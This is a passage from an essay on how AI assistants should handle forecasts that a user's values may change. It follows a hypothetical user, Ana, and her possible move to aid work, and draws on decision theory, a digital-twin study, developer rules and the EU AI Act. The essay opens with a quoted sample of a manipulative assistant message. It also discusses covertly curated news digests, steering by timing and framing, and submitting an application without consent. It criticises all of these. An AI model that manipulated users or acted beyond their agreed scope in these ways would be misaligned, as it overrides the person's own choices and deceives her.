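> "I know you said you want to stay, but I've read ten years of your mail, and you're always happiest when you're helping people. Almost everyone who does this says it was the best decision they ever made. The woman you could become would never forgive you for another year of spreadsheets. Applications close on Friday. I've filled in the form, so you only have to press send."

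Much of the bad version could be true. The deadline may be real, and almost everyone who went may say that. But the assistant leaves out that those people wanted to go, and it presents a change in Ana's values as something it found in her mail. It also attributes a grievance to a future Ana who will exist only if she goes. By the last sentence, it is trying to get her to apply instead of telling her about the post.

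### Talking to a simulated later self

An assistant could also let Ana talk to the person it predicts she would become. *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 192 people in the United States aged 18 to 28. Each participant named an important decision for the coming year in which they were unsure which of two options to choose. Most decisions concerned education, careers or moving, such as whether to take a job in New York or stay put.

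Participants answered questions about their goals and values and supplied a photograph and a voice recording. The system aged the face in the photograph by 30 years, cloned the voice and used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to write memories for an older self who had chosen a particular option. Participants then talked to this older self for about seven to ten minutes.

The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups. One group met only the self who had chosen A, another met only the self who had chosen B, and a third met both. A fourth group met both and a self who had chosen option C, which the system had invented. If someone torn between becoming a doctor and becoming an engineer had mentioned a love of teaching, C might be a professorship in bioengineering. The 37 people in the control group instead thought the decision over in their usual way.

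| Simulated selves | People | Change counted | Share who changed | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 38 | Moved to A | 18.4% | 8.1% |
| B only | 39 | Moved to B | 15.4% | 5.3% |
| A and B | 38 | Moved to A or B | 34.2% | 10.8% |
| A, B and C | 40 | Chose C | 20.0% | 2.7% |

The evidence that a single simulated self moves people towards its own option is weak. The paper's abstract calls the effect significant, but the p-values in the results are 0.068 and 0.054, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the simulations made no difference.) For option A, the percentages correspond to seven people out of 38 against three out of 37. A standard two-sided test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.3, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The paper also gives the control group's movement towards B as 5.3% in one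 place and 2.7% in another. The evidence for two and three selves is stronger, with p-values of about 0.03 on the same test.

The table's figure for two selves counts movement in both directions, while the figures for one self count movement in only one, so the table doesn't show that two selves persuade better than one. Of the people who met both selves, about 21% moved to A and 13% moved to B. People who met only the A self moved to A about as often, so meeting the B self as well didn't stop people from moving to A. Showing both sides seems to have spread the influence over two options without reducing it.

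The result for option C is the closest to Ana's case, since the system had thought of C and the person hadn't. Eight of the 40 people chose it. But nobody in the control group heard of an option C, so the experiment can't show whether the talking portrait persuaded those eight or whether one sentence suggesting the idea would have had the same effect. A group that only read the suggestion would have settled this. The participants were also all undecided, whereas Ana has said that she wants to stay.

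Participants most valued hearing how the life had gone overall and what it had achieved, rating this 5.85 on average. The life's meaning and purpose came next at 5.70, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. They rated the realism of the face at 5.33 and the emotional side at 5.01. An assistant could put most of what they valued into a page of text. The simulations also did no better than ordinary reflection at reducing people's inner conflict over the decision or increasing their sense of control.

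Poonsiriwong and colleagues measured people's stated intentions straight after the conversation. They didn't measure what people went on to do, or whether the simulated lives were accurate, which nobody could check for 30 years. They also wrote the simulations to show each choice turning out well, so every older self was content with its choice. A simulated Ana built this way would approve of the aid post regardless of the forecast.

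If the assistant thinks the odds are even, half of the later selves it shows Ana should regret going. It should also show her a version of herself who stayed. This would correct the optimism, but a conversation would still contain far more detail than any forecast can support. In one of the paper's sample lines, the older self drinks coffee on the porch with a partner. Ana's forecast covers only a preference, but details like the porch and partner make a life easy to believe in. Showing her a later self therefore requires much more accuracy than telling her the odds. It also requires her explicit consent, since it uses her own face and voice to influence her. Villiger doubts that a simulation would bring her closer to that life than someone who has lived it would, and returned aid workers can at least answer from memory.

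### Recommending

A recommendation adds a judgement to the forecast. To tell Ana that she should go, the assistant has to compare how much she would value each life, allow for what might go wrong and decide how much her later self counts. A forecast that she would rank the post higher is not enough to do any of these. If she asks for a recommendation, she has consented to receiving one, but not to the assistant using its own values to decide what the forecast leaves open.

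The AI can state what its recommendation assumes about Ana's values. With the numbers used earlier, it could say, "I'd go if you care about who you'd be in two years almost as much as about who you are now, but I'd stay if you mostly care about the life you have." Ana can then disagree with the assumption, which is harder to do if the AI only says "you should go".

A recommendation can do the most harm when Ana defers to it. The assistant has probably read more about aid work than she ever will, and she may conclude from that that it also knows better how to weigh a career against a new life. A recommendation she didn't ask for has another problem, because she has already told the assistant what she wants.

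### Steering and acting

Steering works through ordering, defaults, framing or timing instead of reasons. Some of it is unavoidable, because if the assistant shows Ana ten courses, one has to come first. The test is whether she would recognise the rule behind the order as hers. Sorting by price or start date easily meets that test, and so does putting language courses first because she asked for that. The assistant would fail it by putting the course most likely to lead her abroad at the top because of a forecast she rejected.

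A more accurate forecast makes steering worse in one respect, because it makes the steering more effective without giving Ana any more say in it. An assistant that can predict what would change her mind can also choose to show her the advertisement on a Sunday evening when she is tired. She can consent to steering, as when she asks the assistant to keep junk food off the shopping list, but only if she knows the direction and has chosen it.

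When the assistant acts for Ana, it can take away her chance to decide altogether. Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou argue in *The Intercepted Self* that AI assistants increasingly "intercept" people's initiatives by anticipating them. A person who asks her phone when to leave for a meeting saves time, but no longer looks through her mail and calendar to find out. Skipping those steps matters little for a meeting, but the steps of a job application may be how Ana discovers what she wants. Trying to write why she would be good at the work could make her keen to do it, or she could find that she has nothing to write.

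*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), by Gabriel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a limit on such action. According to Schiller and colleagues, it defines an assistant as a system that plans and carries out actions on the user's behalf in line with the user's expectations, which means avoiding actions that would surprise her. An application to an aid agency would greatly surprise Ana, so this standard forbids it.

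But Ana's expectations can change. After eighteen months of reading about aid workers in her morning digest, she might not be surprised by the same application, and the assistant would have brought it within the limit by its own influence. Surprise is a good warning sign, but if she isn't surprised, that shows only that she is used to what the assistant does.

What Ana has agreed to sets a firmer limit. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe principles for AI agents that the company adopted in September 2025. Under these principles, an assistant should act only within a scope that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, prefer reversible actions, and disclose irreversible ones. What counts as implicit agreement is open to some argument. If Ana asks the assistant to handle her mail, that plausibly covers confirming a dentist's appointment, but it doesn't cover writing to an employer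 she has never heard of, however likely she would be to thank the assistant for it in two years.

### Helping someone aspire

An assistant may still do more than serve the values a person already has. People also set out to acquire new values, and they often need help. In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard describes a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to love classical music. For now, concerts bore her, and she may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony.

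Callard says that such a student acts on a "proleptic" reason, one that anticipates a value she doesn't fully grasp. The near side of the reason is something that already appeals to her, such as the chocolate or her teacher's praise. The far side is the value of music itself, of which she has only a vague idea. She cares about more than these rewards, but she still needs the class because she doesn't yet fully understand the value of music.

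Callard distinguishes aspiration from ambition. A student who takes a music class to impress her colleagues already understands what she wants from it, and could get it without ever caring about music. The aspiring student knows that her present reasons are inadequate and hopes to replace them. When she is bored, she blames her listening, because she judges herself by the standards of the music lover she hopes to be.

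In that sense, the later self does have authority over the present one, but that authority comes from the student's own attempt to become that person. A prediction that she would love music if somebody played it to her for two years wouldn't give the later self the same authority. Ana isn't making any such attempt, so the assistant doesn't yet have one to help with.

That could change. Suppose Ana reads an aid worker's letters and keeps feeling that the writer has understood something she hasn't. She tells the assistant that she would like to know what it is. The assistant can now help by finding an evening class or a local charity that needs volunteers, and by suggesting small trial steps. It can also provide some of the near side, as teachers often do, perhaps by reminding her how well the last session went.

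Whether the assistant is helping Ana aspire or recruiting her depends more on who keeps her interest going than on where it came from. A friend may have lent her the letters, and many lifelong passions began with someone else's enthusiasm. The project is becoming hers if she starts to ask questions that the assistant didn't suggest and can say in her own words what draws her, but not if she keeps going only because the assistant praises her every evening.

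A recruiter could also exploit Callard's account. If boredom can mean that the student hasn't learned to listen yet, an assistant can explain away every doubt Ana has. When volunteering bores her, it can tell her that the meaning comes later. That is sometimes true, but sects make the same claim. Her boredom alone doesn't show whether she is a beginner or doesn't care for this work.

One practical check is how the assistant responds if Ana wants to stop. An assistant that is helping her find out about a value should help her quit as readily as it helped her begin. It should also put her in touch with both people who quit the work and people who stayed, so they can tell her what their own early boredom turned into. An assistant acting as a recruiter succeeds only if she takes up the work, so it has a reason to keep her away from those who quit.

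### What developers' rules say

AI companies publish rules for how they intend their assistants to treat people's choices. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledges that the company's models don't yet follow it fully. It ranks instructions by authority. Rules that nobody can override come first, followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, the instructions of the developer who built the product, the user's instructions and finally guidelines that context can override. Anything the assistant has written has no authority.

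Ana's condition that she stays in her city is a user's instruction, so the forecast, which is the assistant's own output, fairly clearly can't override it. A later instruction from the same person replaces an earlier one that it contradicts. If Ana ever asks to move abroad, the assistant should help her do it, but it shouldn't act as if she had already asked. On a plain reading, the same rule would also let her cancel an order like Odysseus's, since asking for the flight home would replace her earlier instruction not to book it.

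Predictions about Ana do have a small role. To avoid paternalism, OpenAI places as many rules as it can among the guidelines, which an assistant may set aside based on background knowledge or the user's history. If Ana has always preferred blunt answers, the assistant can be blunt without asking. Setting aside what she has said about her job would go much further.

The *Model Spec* also forbids using OpenAI's models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI says that its models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid "steering users with an agenda". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds the aim of optimising answers for the user's benefit rather than for revenue. These statements count against an assistant that promotes aid work because an agency pays for recruits. They count less clearly against one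 that steers Ana for what it predicts will be her own good, because that could be described as benefiting her.

Ana is less protected if another company builds her assistant on OpenAI's technology, because that company's instructions then outrank hers, within the rules that nobody can override. OpenAI trusts that companies which restrict their users too much will lose out to competitors. That may well happen to a company whose assistant refuses to book flights. It is less likely if the assistant quietly makes foreign jobs look attractive, since users would have to notice this before leaving because of it.

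*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its assistant, Claude, to behave. The document relies more on judgement about the person's good than on a ranking of instructions. Claude should give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate wishes, but it should avoid paternalism and respect her right to make decisions about her own life. The document also accepts reliance on Claude that the person would endorse on reflection; for example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it.

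That standard works well for code because the person's values will be much the same before and after she reflects. But if Ana reflected now, she would reject the assistant's influence, while the aid worker would approve of it on reflection. The phrase "on reflection" leaves open which of them should reflect, so the standard has the same problem as the "as judged by themselves" test.

The constitution's limits on method are more useful here. Askell and colleagues want Claude to influence beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, they take that as a sign that something has gone wrong. Ana's secretly curated digest fails this check whichever version of Ana does the reflecting. But an assistant convinced it was helping her might be comfortable disclosing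 the plan yet never mention it, so requiring disclosure would be safer.

The two sets of rules would probably lead to different behaviour for the milder actions in the table, but neither could justify submitting the application. An assistant concerned with Ana's long-term flourishing has more reason to mention the post, and is also more at risk of pestering her about it. One that works mainly from her instructions has more reason to only plan the year.

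Two more sections of OpenAI's *Model Spec* are relevant to how an assistant should tell Ana about the forecast. OpenAI says an October 2025 section on supporting people's ties to the wider world discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. An August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". An assistant that followed that section's title would have to tell Ana that nobody has tested forecasts like this one.

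### What the EU's ban on manipulation covers

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies only if a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques whose aim or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision. She must also take a decision that she wouldn't otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

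An assistant that got Ana to give up her job for a dangerous post by inventing glowing reviews of it could well meet all of these conditions, even if the company didn't intend to hurt her. A separate ban on systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of their age, disability or social or economic situation might apply if she were deeply in debt.

The Act doesn't restrict most of the actions in the table. Telling Ana about the forecast, showing her an honestly labelled simulation and openly recommending the post are forms of persuasion that she can see and answer. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines on the ban distinguish this kind of lawful persuasion from manipulation.

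The secret digest is a harder case. The articles in it are genuine and Ana reads them knowingly, so the company could deny that it has deceived her or impaired her judgement. A regulator could reply that concealing the reason for the selection was manipulative, but it would still have to show significant harm. That may be possible if Ana loses her savings or comes home ill. If she goes and loves the life, the company can call her to testify that the digest did her no harm.

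The Act protects people's ability to make informed decisions, but it has no rule about which values to use in measuring harm when a system has changed a person's values. The harm condition also makes the Act hard to apply to small effects. In the earlier example, a company's minor adjustments led 50,000 extra people to move abroad for work. Each of them may have made an informed decision and come to little harm, and none could show that they would otherwise have stayed.

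## Keeping the choice reversible

Nobody can tell Ana for certain what she would value after two years abroad, so it seems sensible for her to prefer choices she can undo. She can keep her job and flat this year and still leave next year, but if she gives them up, she may never get them back. Economists have worked out what being able to choose later is worth, beginning with decisions about land.

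### The value of deciding later

Suppose a town could build a dam worth 10 in a wild valley. People may come to value the wild valley at 16 or at 0, with equal probability, so it is worth 8 on average. If the town had to decide now, it would do better to build. If it can wait until it knows how people value the valley, it can keep the valley in the first case and build the dam in the second. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 10 = 13, ignoring the cost of the delay. The extra 3 is called the quasi-option value, an idea Arrow and Fisher introduced in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment, so it exists only if there is more to learn.

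Hanemann (1985) explains in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whether or not the development went ahead. Ana will learn some of what she needs to know that way, such as whether her father's health holds up. But she would learn how aid work changes her mainly by doing it, so she won't find out much about that by waiting at home.

Kreps (1979) applied a similar idea to uncertain tastes in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*. He studied choices between sets of options, such as menus, from which a person will later pick one item. Suppose Ana books a restaurant a week ahead. One restaurant serves only fish, another only curry, and a third serves both. There is an even chance that on the night she will value fish at 10 and curry at 2, or the reverse. Each of the one-dish restaurants is worth 6 to her, but the third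 is worth 10 because she can decide when she gets there. In general:

Value of a menu = the sum, over her possible future tastes, of (the probability of that taste × the value of the best item on the menu by that taste)

Conversely, Kreps reasoned that if someone never considers a menu worse than a smaller one contained in it, and her choices meet some further conditions, she behaves as if she were uncertain about her future tastes. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) combines the two ideas by basing the value of conserving nature on uncertainty about future preferences. Under certain conditions, this has the same effect as discounting future benefits less heavily.

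People can only allow for tastes they have thought of. Ana has never imagined wanting to do aid work, so keeping that option open seems worthless to her. A forecast can show her that the option may have value, even if it is too uncertain to support a recommendation. This gives her a reason not to rule out the post carelessly, though the forecast's uncertainty is also a reason to be careful about giving up her home.

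### A trial before committing

Suppose Ana has an even chance of coming to value the post, as in the earlier base-rate example. If she does, going is worth 40 more to her than staying. If she doesn't, it is worth 60 less, because she will have given up her job and flat for a post she doesn't value. Compared with staying, committing now is worth 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 60 = −10, so she should stay.

Suppose the agency offers her a one-month trial in the post while her employer keeps her job open. The lost pay and trouble count as a loss of 5. If the trial shows for certain whether she would come to value the work, she will stay only if the answer is yes, so the trial is worth 0.5 × 40 − 5 = 15.

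A real trial would sometimes mislead her. If it is right 80% of the time, there is a 40% chance that she continues and comes to prize the work, and a 10% chance that she continues and comes to regret it. The trial is worth 0.4 × 40 − 0.1 × 60 − 5 = 5. The table shows how quickly this value falls as accuracy drops, assuming that she follows the result each time.

| How often the trial is right | Goes on and prizes it | Goes on and regrets it | Value of the trial |
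|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 0% | 15 |
| 80% | 40% | 10% | 5 |
| 70% | 35% | 15% | 0 |
| 60% | 30% | 20% | −5 |

A trial that is right 70% of the time is no better than staying at home, because its mistakes are expensive.

Ana could also make the post easier to leave. If she took unpaid leave instead of resigning, and sublet her flat, she might lose 15 instead of 60 from a bad start. Going would then be worth 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 15 = 12.5 without a separate trial, provided she realized early that it was going badly and left. Once she is interested, the assistant could check her employer's rules on leave and the terms of her lease.

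### What the calculation leaves out

The gain of 40 has to be measured by somebody's values. On the numbers used earlier, going is worth 45 more than staying by the aid worker's values (85 against 40), but 10 less by Ana's present values (50 against 60). If we measure each life by the values of the woman living it, going is worth 25 more (85 against 60).

After subtracting 5 for the trial itself, a perfect trial is therefore worth 17.5 by the aid worker's values, and 7.5 if each life counts at the value it has for the woman living it. By Ana's present values it is worth −5, because she would stay at home whatever the result. So she can't use the value of a trial to decide which set of values to go by.

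A short trial may also differ from two years of the work. The agency might send visitors to its best-run project, and nobody there would depend on someone who was leaving in four weeks. If almost everybody loves the first month, including those who would be miserable by the second year, they will all go on, and the trial will be worth −10 − 5 = −15, which is worse than committing straight away. If almost everybody is homesick for the first month, they will all go home, including the half who would have come to value the work.

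A month abroad could also change Ana's values. A month intense enough to teach her how two years would change them may already have caused part of that change, and a milder one may not teach her much. Paul made a similar point about people who learn what parenthood is like by helping to raise a sibling. But this is a matter of degree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Amy Kind argues that someone with a good enough imagination can gradually scale up from babysitting to being a parent. A month at the post would at least give Ana more to scale up from than heat and paperwork.

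### Ullmann-Margalit's big decisions

In *Opting*, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit argues that ordinary decision theory suits middle-sized decisions but not the biggest personal ones. She calls making one of these big decisions "opting", and gives King Edward VIII's abdication for the woman he loved as a possible example. Opting is likely to transform a person's beliefs and values. It is also irrevocable, because going back is either impossible or far too difficult. The person knows all this and believes she has a real choice. Afterwards, the life she rejected keeps what Ullmann-Margalit calls a "shadow presence", and she may judge the life she chose against it.

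A choice is rational relative to someone's beliefs and desires, and opting changes both. It may even change what the person notices and what she treats as evidence. Even if she gathers all the facts and reasons perfectly, she has to choose using her present beliefs and desires, without knowing what will replace them. Ullmann-Margalit concludes that the usual notion of rational choice doesn't cover these cases, but leaves open whether people can still opt reasonably.

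She does suggest one reasonable strategy, which is to break the decision into smaller steps that can each be reversed. Someone who is offered a professorship in a country she has never visited could first teach there for a term, then return for a year with her family, and only then decide. By then, it may no longer feel like a big decision. Ana could break up her own decision in much the same way.

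Sunstein (2023), in *Second-Order Decisions*, recommends small, reversible steps when people lack reliable information and have reason to fear unexpected harm. He cites computer experiments in which the psychologist Dietrich Dörner asked people to solve the problems of a simulated region, for example by drilling wells or improving the care of cattle. Most participants eventually caused disasters because they overlooked side effects. The few who succeeded took small steps and adjusted their plans as they went. This is some evidence for trying things gradually, but a simulated disaster is easy to recognise, whereas Ana's idea of a good result might change with each step she took.

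### Reversing circumstances and reversing values

The assistant could truthfully tell Ana that she can fly home whenever she likes. Flying home would return her to her old circumstances, but she might no longer want them. Ullmann-Margalit thinks the idea of going back may not make sense after opting, because the person who made the decision has changed. You can still wish to be your former self, but only as you might wish to be someone else, such as a Rothschild.

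A return ticket therefore protects Ana if she goes and dislikes the work. It does little to protect her present values if she changes and never wants to use it. If she objects to going because she doesn't want to change in that way, the ticket doesn't address her objection.

Ana's circumstances can also be harder to restore than her values. After four months abroad, she might want her old life as much as before but find that her employer has replaced her. She would probably suffer more than if her values had changed, because she would still want what she had lost.

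A change may count as irreversible even if the only obstacle to undoing it is that the person likes the result. Someone who has learned to read wouldn't agree to forget how, and nobody would call her trapped, but a contented member of a sect would also refuse to go back. *Big Decisions* (2006), a later version of Ullmann-Margalit's essay, mentions a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring when they did. He eventually had a child, became boring in the way he had feared, and was happy. His happiness doesn't show whether he chose well, because the change itself produced his approval.

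We may learn more from how the changed person thinks about her old life than from whether she wants it back. Ullmann-Margalit distinguishes opting from converting, in which the person feels that she has no choice and typically comes to see her previous life as wrong or wicked. After two years abroad, Ana can properly reconsider her decision if she can still explain why a sensible woman might prefer to live at home. She is unlikely to reconsider it if she can speak of that life only with contempt, even if the flight home is cheap. Her contempt doesn't prove her wrong, since some people leave lives that deserve it.

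Some changes in values may fade once a person's circumstances change back. Pettigrew cites evidence that emigrants' values move at least partly towards those of their new country, so moving home might bring back some of Ana's old priorities. But she would have to move home first, and she might not want to.

It therefore seems best to call Ana's choice fully reversible only if she could restore her old circumstances without more hardship than she could bear, and her values could still lead her to want them back. By this standard, a month abroad with her job held open is probably quite reversible. Two years abroad is much less reversible, even with the same return ticket, and if the assistant mentions the ticket, it should tell her this.

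### Records, cooling-off periods and reviews

A cooling-off period puts time between a decision and its effects. If Ana decides to resign after an inspiring talk, a two-week delay gives her a chance to notice that the mood has passed. The delay helps much less if her values have changed lastingly, because she will still have the new ones two weeks later. For changes of that kind, the delay should come before the experience that might change her, while she can still judge it by her present values.

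A written record can help after that. Before she leaves, Ana could write down what she likes about her life, what she is afraid of losing and what would make her come home. People remember their earlier attitudes imperfectly, so two years later she may honestly believe that she always found her job dull, and the record would let her check. It should be in her own words, because an assistant's summary could make her reasons sound weaker than they were. Even so, she could read it and conclude that she had been timid.

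Scheduled reviews give her an occasion to read it. They work best just before she loses an option. If her employer will hold her job for six months, a review in the fifth month is much more useful than one after a year. If she does nothing, she will come home if her stay has to be renewed, but remain if she has to resign to leave. Ana can choose between these arrangements before she goes, and she could ask her sister to join the review so that someone who knew her before the move can comment.

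A review still leaves the decision to Ana's later self. Sunstein describes putting off a choice as delegating it to one's future self, who may know more or be under less pressure. He compares the risks with those of delegating to another person, whose aims may differ from one's own. Ana's later self would know far more about aid work than Ana does now, but might care much less about home. Reviews can help her later self use that knowledge, but they can't guarantee that she will judge by Ana's present values.

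### When commitment is better

Some goods are available only to people who give up the option of leaving. A parent who planned to reconsider being a parent every year would be a worse one, and a vow that either side can drop at will barely commits them. Someone who quits the violin whenever a month goes badly won't learn to play it well.

Commitment can increase the value of ordinary work too. Suppose Ana now has a 75% chance of coming to value the post if she commits to it. Committing is worth 0.75 × 40 − 0.25 × 60 = 15. If she keeps her way home open throughout, she avoids the bad outcome but loses 5 either way. The agency may also give her only minor tasks, and she may hold back from making friends, reducing the value of the good outcome from 40 to 15. Keeping the option is then worth 0.75 × 15 − 5 = 6.25, less than committing. These figures leave out the effect on the local staff, who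 would have to train someone who might leave within weeks.

Adding an option can also make a menu worse if the option is a temptation, which violates Kreps's condition that a menu is never worse than a smaller one contained in it. Someone giving up smoking may prefer a house without cigarettes to one with cigarettes she could choose not to smoke. An order from Ana not to book her an early flight home would likewise remove a tempting option.

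An opportunity may disappear while a person waits. If there is a 40% chance that the agency fills the post while Ana is on her trial, even a perfect trial is worth only 0.5 × 0.6 × 40 − 5 = 7. If the trial is right only 80% of the time, it is worthwhile only if the chance of the post still being there is more than half. Both results assume that she can return to her old life unchanged, but she might miss a promotion during the trial, or lose time with her father that she could not get back.

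Sunstein also warns that small steps favour the status quo. A court that deals with discrimination a little at a time lets unjust practices continue in the meantime. If Ana were stuck in a miserable job, a rule of never doing anything she couldn't easily undo might keep her there for years. The rule does her less harm as things are, since she likes her life. But an assistant that applied it to every user would be promoting one way of living, in which people have fewer children, make fewer vows and less often become really good at anything.

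### Where small steps can lead

Going gradually can also lead someone to a choice she would have refused at the start. Suppose Ana's interest in aid work is 20 out of 100. She agrees to any step that requires up to 15 points more interest than she has, and each step raises her interest to the level it required. An evening talk takes it to 35, weekend volunteering to 50, and a month abroad to 65. She then accepts the two-year post, which requires 80. She would have refused it at the start, when her limit was 35. She agreed to every step and could have gone back after any of them, but she never compared the last one with the life she had at the beginning.

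Ullmann-Margalit calls it drifting when a person makes a series of small decisions and sees only in retrospect that together they determined the shape of her life. She quotes the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann as observing that people can become locked into a marriage or a career without ever definitely deciding on it. They also report a study in which lawbreakers had often arrived at a life of crime in the same way. Sunstein describes a related problem with cigarettes and brownies, where each one may be a reasonable choice but the total does harm.

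Drifting isn't always bad. Many good marriages began with a casual coffee, and someone who had to approve the whole future first would probably have turned it down. Drifting is more worrying when somebody else has planned the steps. Ullmann-Margalit points out that an informed spectator may recognise a big decision where the person herself sees only ordinary ones. An assistant with a forecast is in the spectator's position. If it suggests the talk because it expects the talk to lead to volunteering and eventually to a life abroad, it is following a plan while Ana drifts.

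To avoid this, the assistant should tell her at the first step where it thinks the steps may lead. It might say, "I'm suggesting this talk partly because I think you could end up wanting to work abroad. You can go just for the evening." Before each larger step, it should show her what she wrote at the beginning, so she can compare the step with her original life as well as with the previous step. This shows her how far she has moved, but not how she would have changed without the assistant, which nobody can observe.
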